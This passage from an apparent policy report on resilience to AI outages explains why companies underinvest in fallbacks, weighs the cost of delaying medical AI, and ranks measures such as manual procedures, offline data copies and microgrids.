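### Why companies spend too little

A company that pays for a fallback gets only part of the benefit. Suppose a company has a 2% chance each year of a long AI outage that would cost it $10 million and everyone else $40 million. A fallback costs $500,000 a year and would prevent 80% of both losses.

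benefit to the company = 0.02 × $10 million × 0.8 = $160,000 a year

benefit to everyone = 0.02 × $50 million × 0.8 = $800,000 a year

The fallback is worth its price for society as a whole, but the company would lose $340,000 a year by buying it. (These figures are invented, but US truckers did bear losses from the attack on Maersk that nobody repaid.) Competition makes the company's position worse, because a rival without the fallback can charge less.

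Making the company pay for others' losses would fix the incentive in this example, but courts may not be able to trace those losses, and a bankrupt company can't pay them. A rule that applies to all competitors avoids both problems. Small operators, such as rural water companies, may also need subsidies to afford a fallback.

### The case against more fallbacks

Money spent on fallbacks can't be spent on nurses, and waiting until fallbacks are ready could delay AI that saves lives. Power companies already benefit from AI. CSIS's *AI for the Grid* describes how detailed AI weather forecasts let utilities trim trees and station repair crews before a storm, which shortens blackouts.

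Suppose a medical AI would save 100 lives a year, but a rule requiring hospitals to build a fallback first delays its use by six months. During the delay, 50 people die whom the AI would have saved. If the fallback would save 500 lives in a disaster that has a 1% chance of happening each year, it saves an average of five lives a year and takes ten years to make up for the delay. With these numbers, the rule is hard to defend for a tool that hospitals may replace within five years.

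Hospitals rarely need to build a fallback before adopting an AI tool, because the old method is still there and the staff still know it. The danger comes later, when a hospital cuts staff or throws away the paper forms. A rule could let a hospital use the AI at once but require it to pass a test of working without the AI before it does either. Hospitals would save less money, but patients wouldn't have to wait for the tool.

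### Ranking the measures

This ranking is based on how many kinds of disaster each measure covers and how strong the evidence for it is. The order is a judgment, and the measures in the middle are close.

| Rank | Measure | Breadth | Evidence | Largest gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Enough practiced staff, with paper or manual procedures | Very broad | Moderate: Maersk, hospitals, Ukraine's grid in 2015 | Sick or absent staff, work too fast for people |
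| 2 | Data copies elsewhere, some of them offline | Broad | Strong: Ukraine, the Gulf, Russia | No power or connection |
| 3 | Software that steps down | Broad | Moderate, mostly from ordinary software | Loss of local computers |
| 4 | Local models and small microgrids | Broad | Good for microgrids, weak for local models | Damaged equipment, missing data |
| 5 | Sites that can lose two of their number | Medium | Moderate | Region-wide damage, software faults |
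| 6 | Switching providers | Medium | Good for one company, untested for mass switching | Everyone switching at once |
| 7 | Spare transformers and grid protection | Narrow | Moderate | Anything but damage to the grid |
| 8 | Chip factories and stockpiles | Narrow | Weak | Short outages |
| 9 | Air defense, burial and pulse shielding of data centers | Narrow | Mixed | Most peacetime disasters |

The evidence is stronger for data copies than for practiced staff, but data copies rank second because people still have to use the data. The order would change for some buyers. A government that expects a war over Taiwan might put chip supplies near the top, and a bank that already has good manual procedures would probably gain more from another copy of its records.
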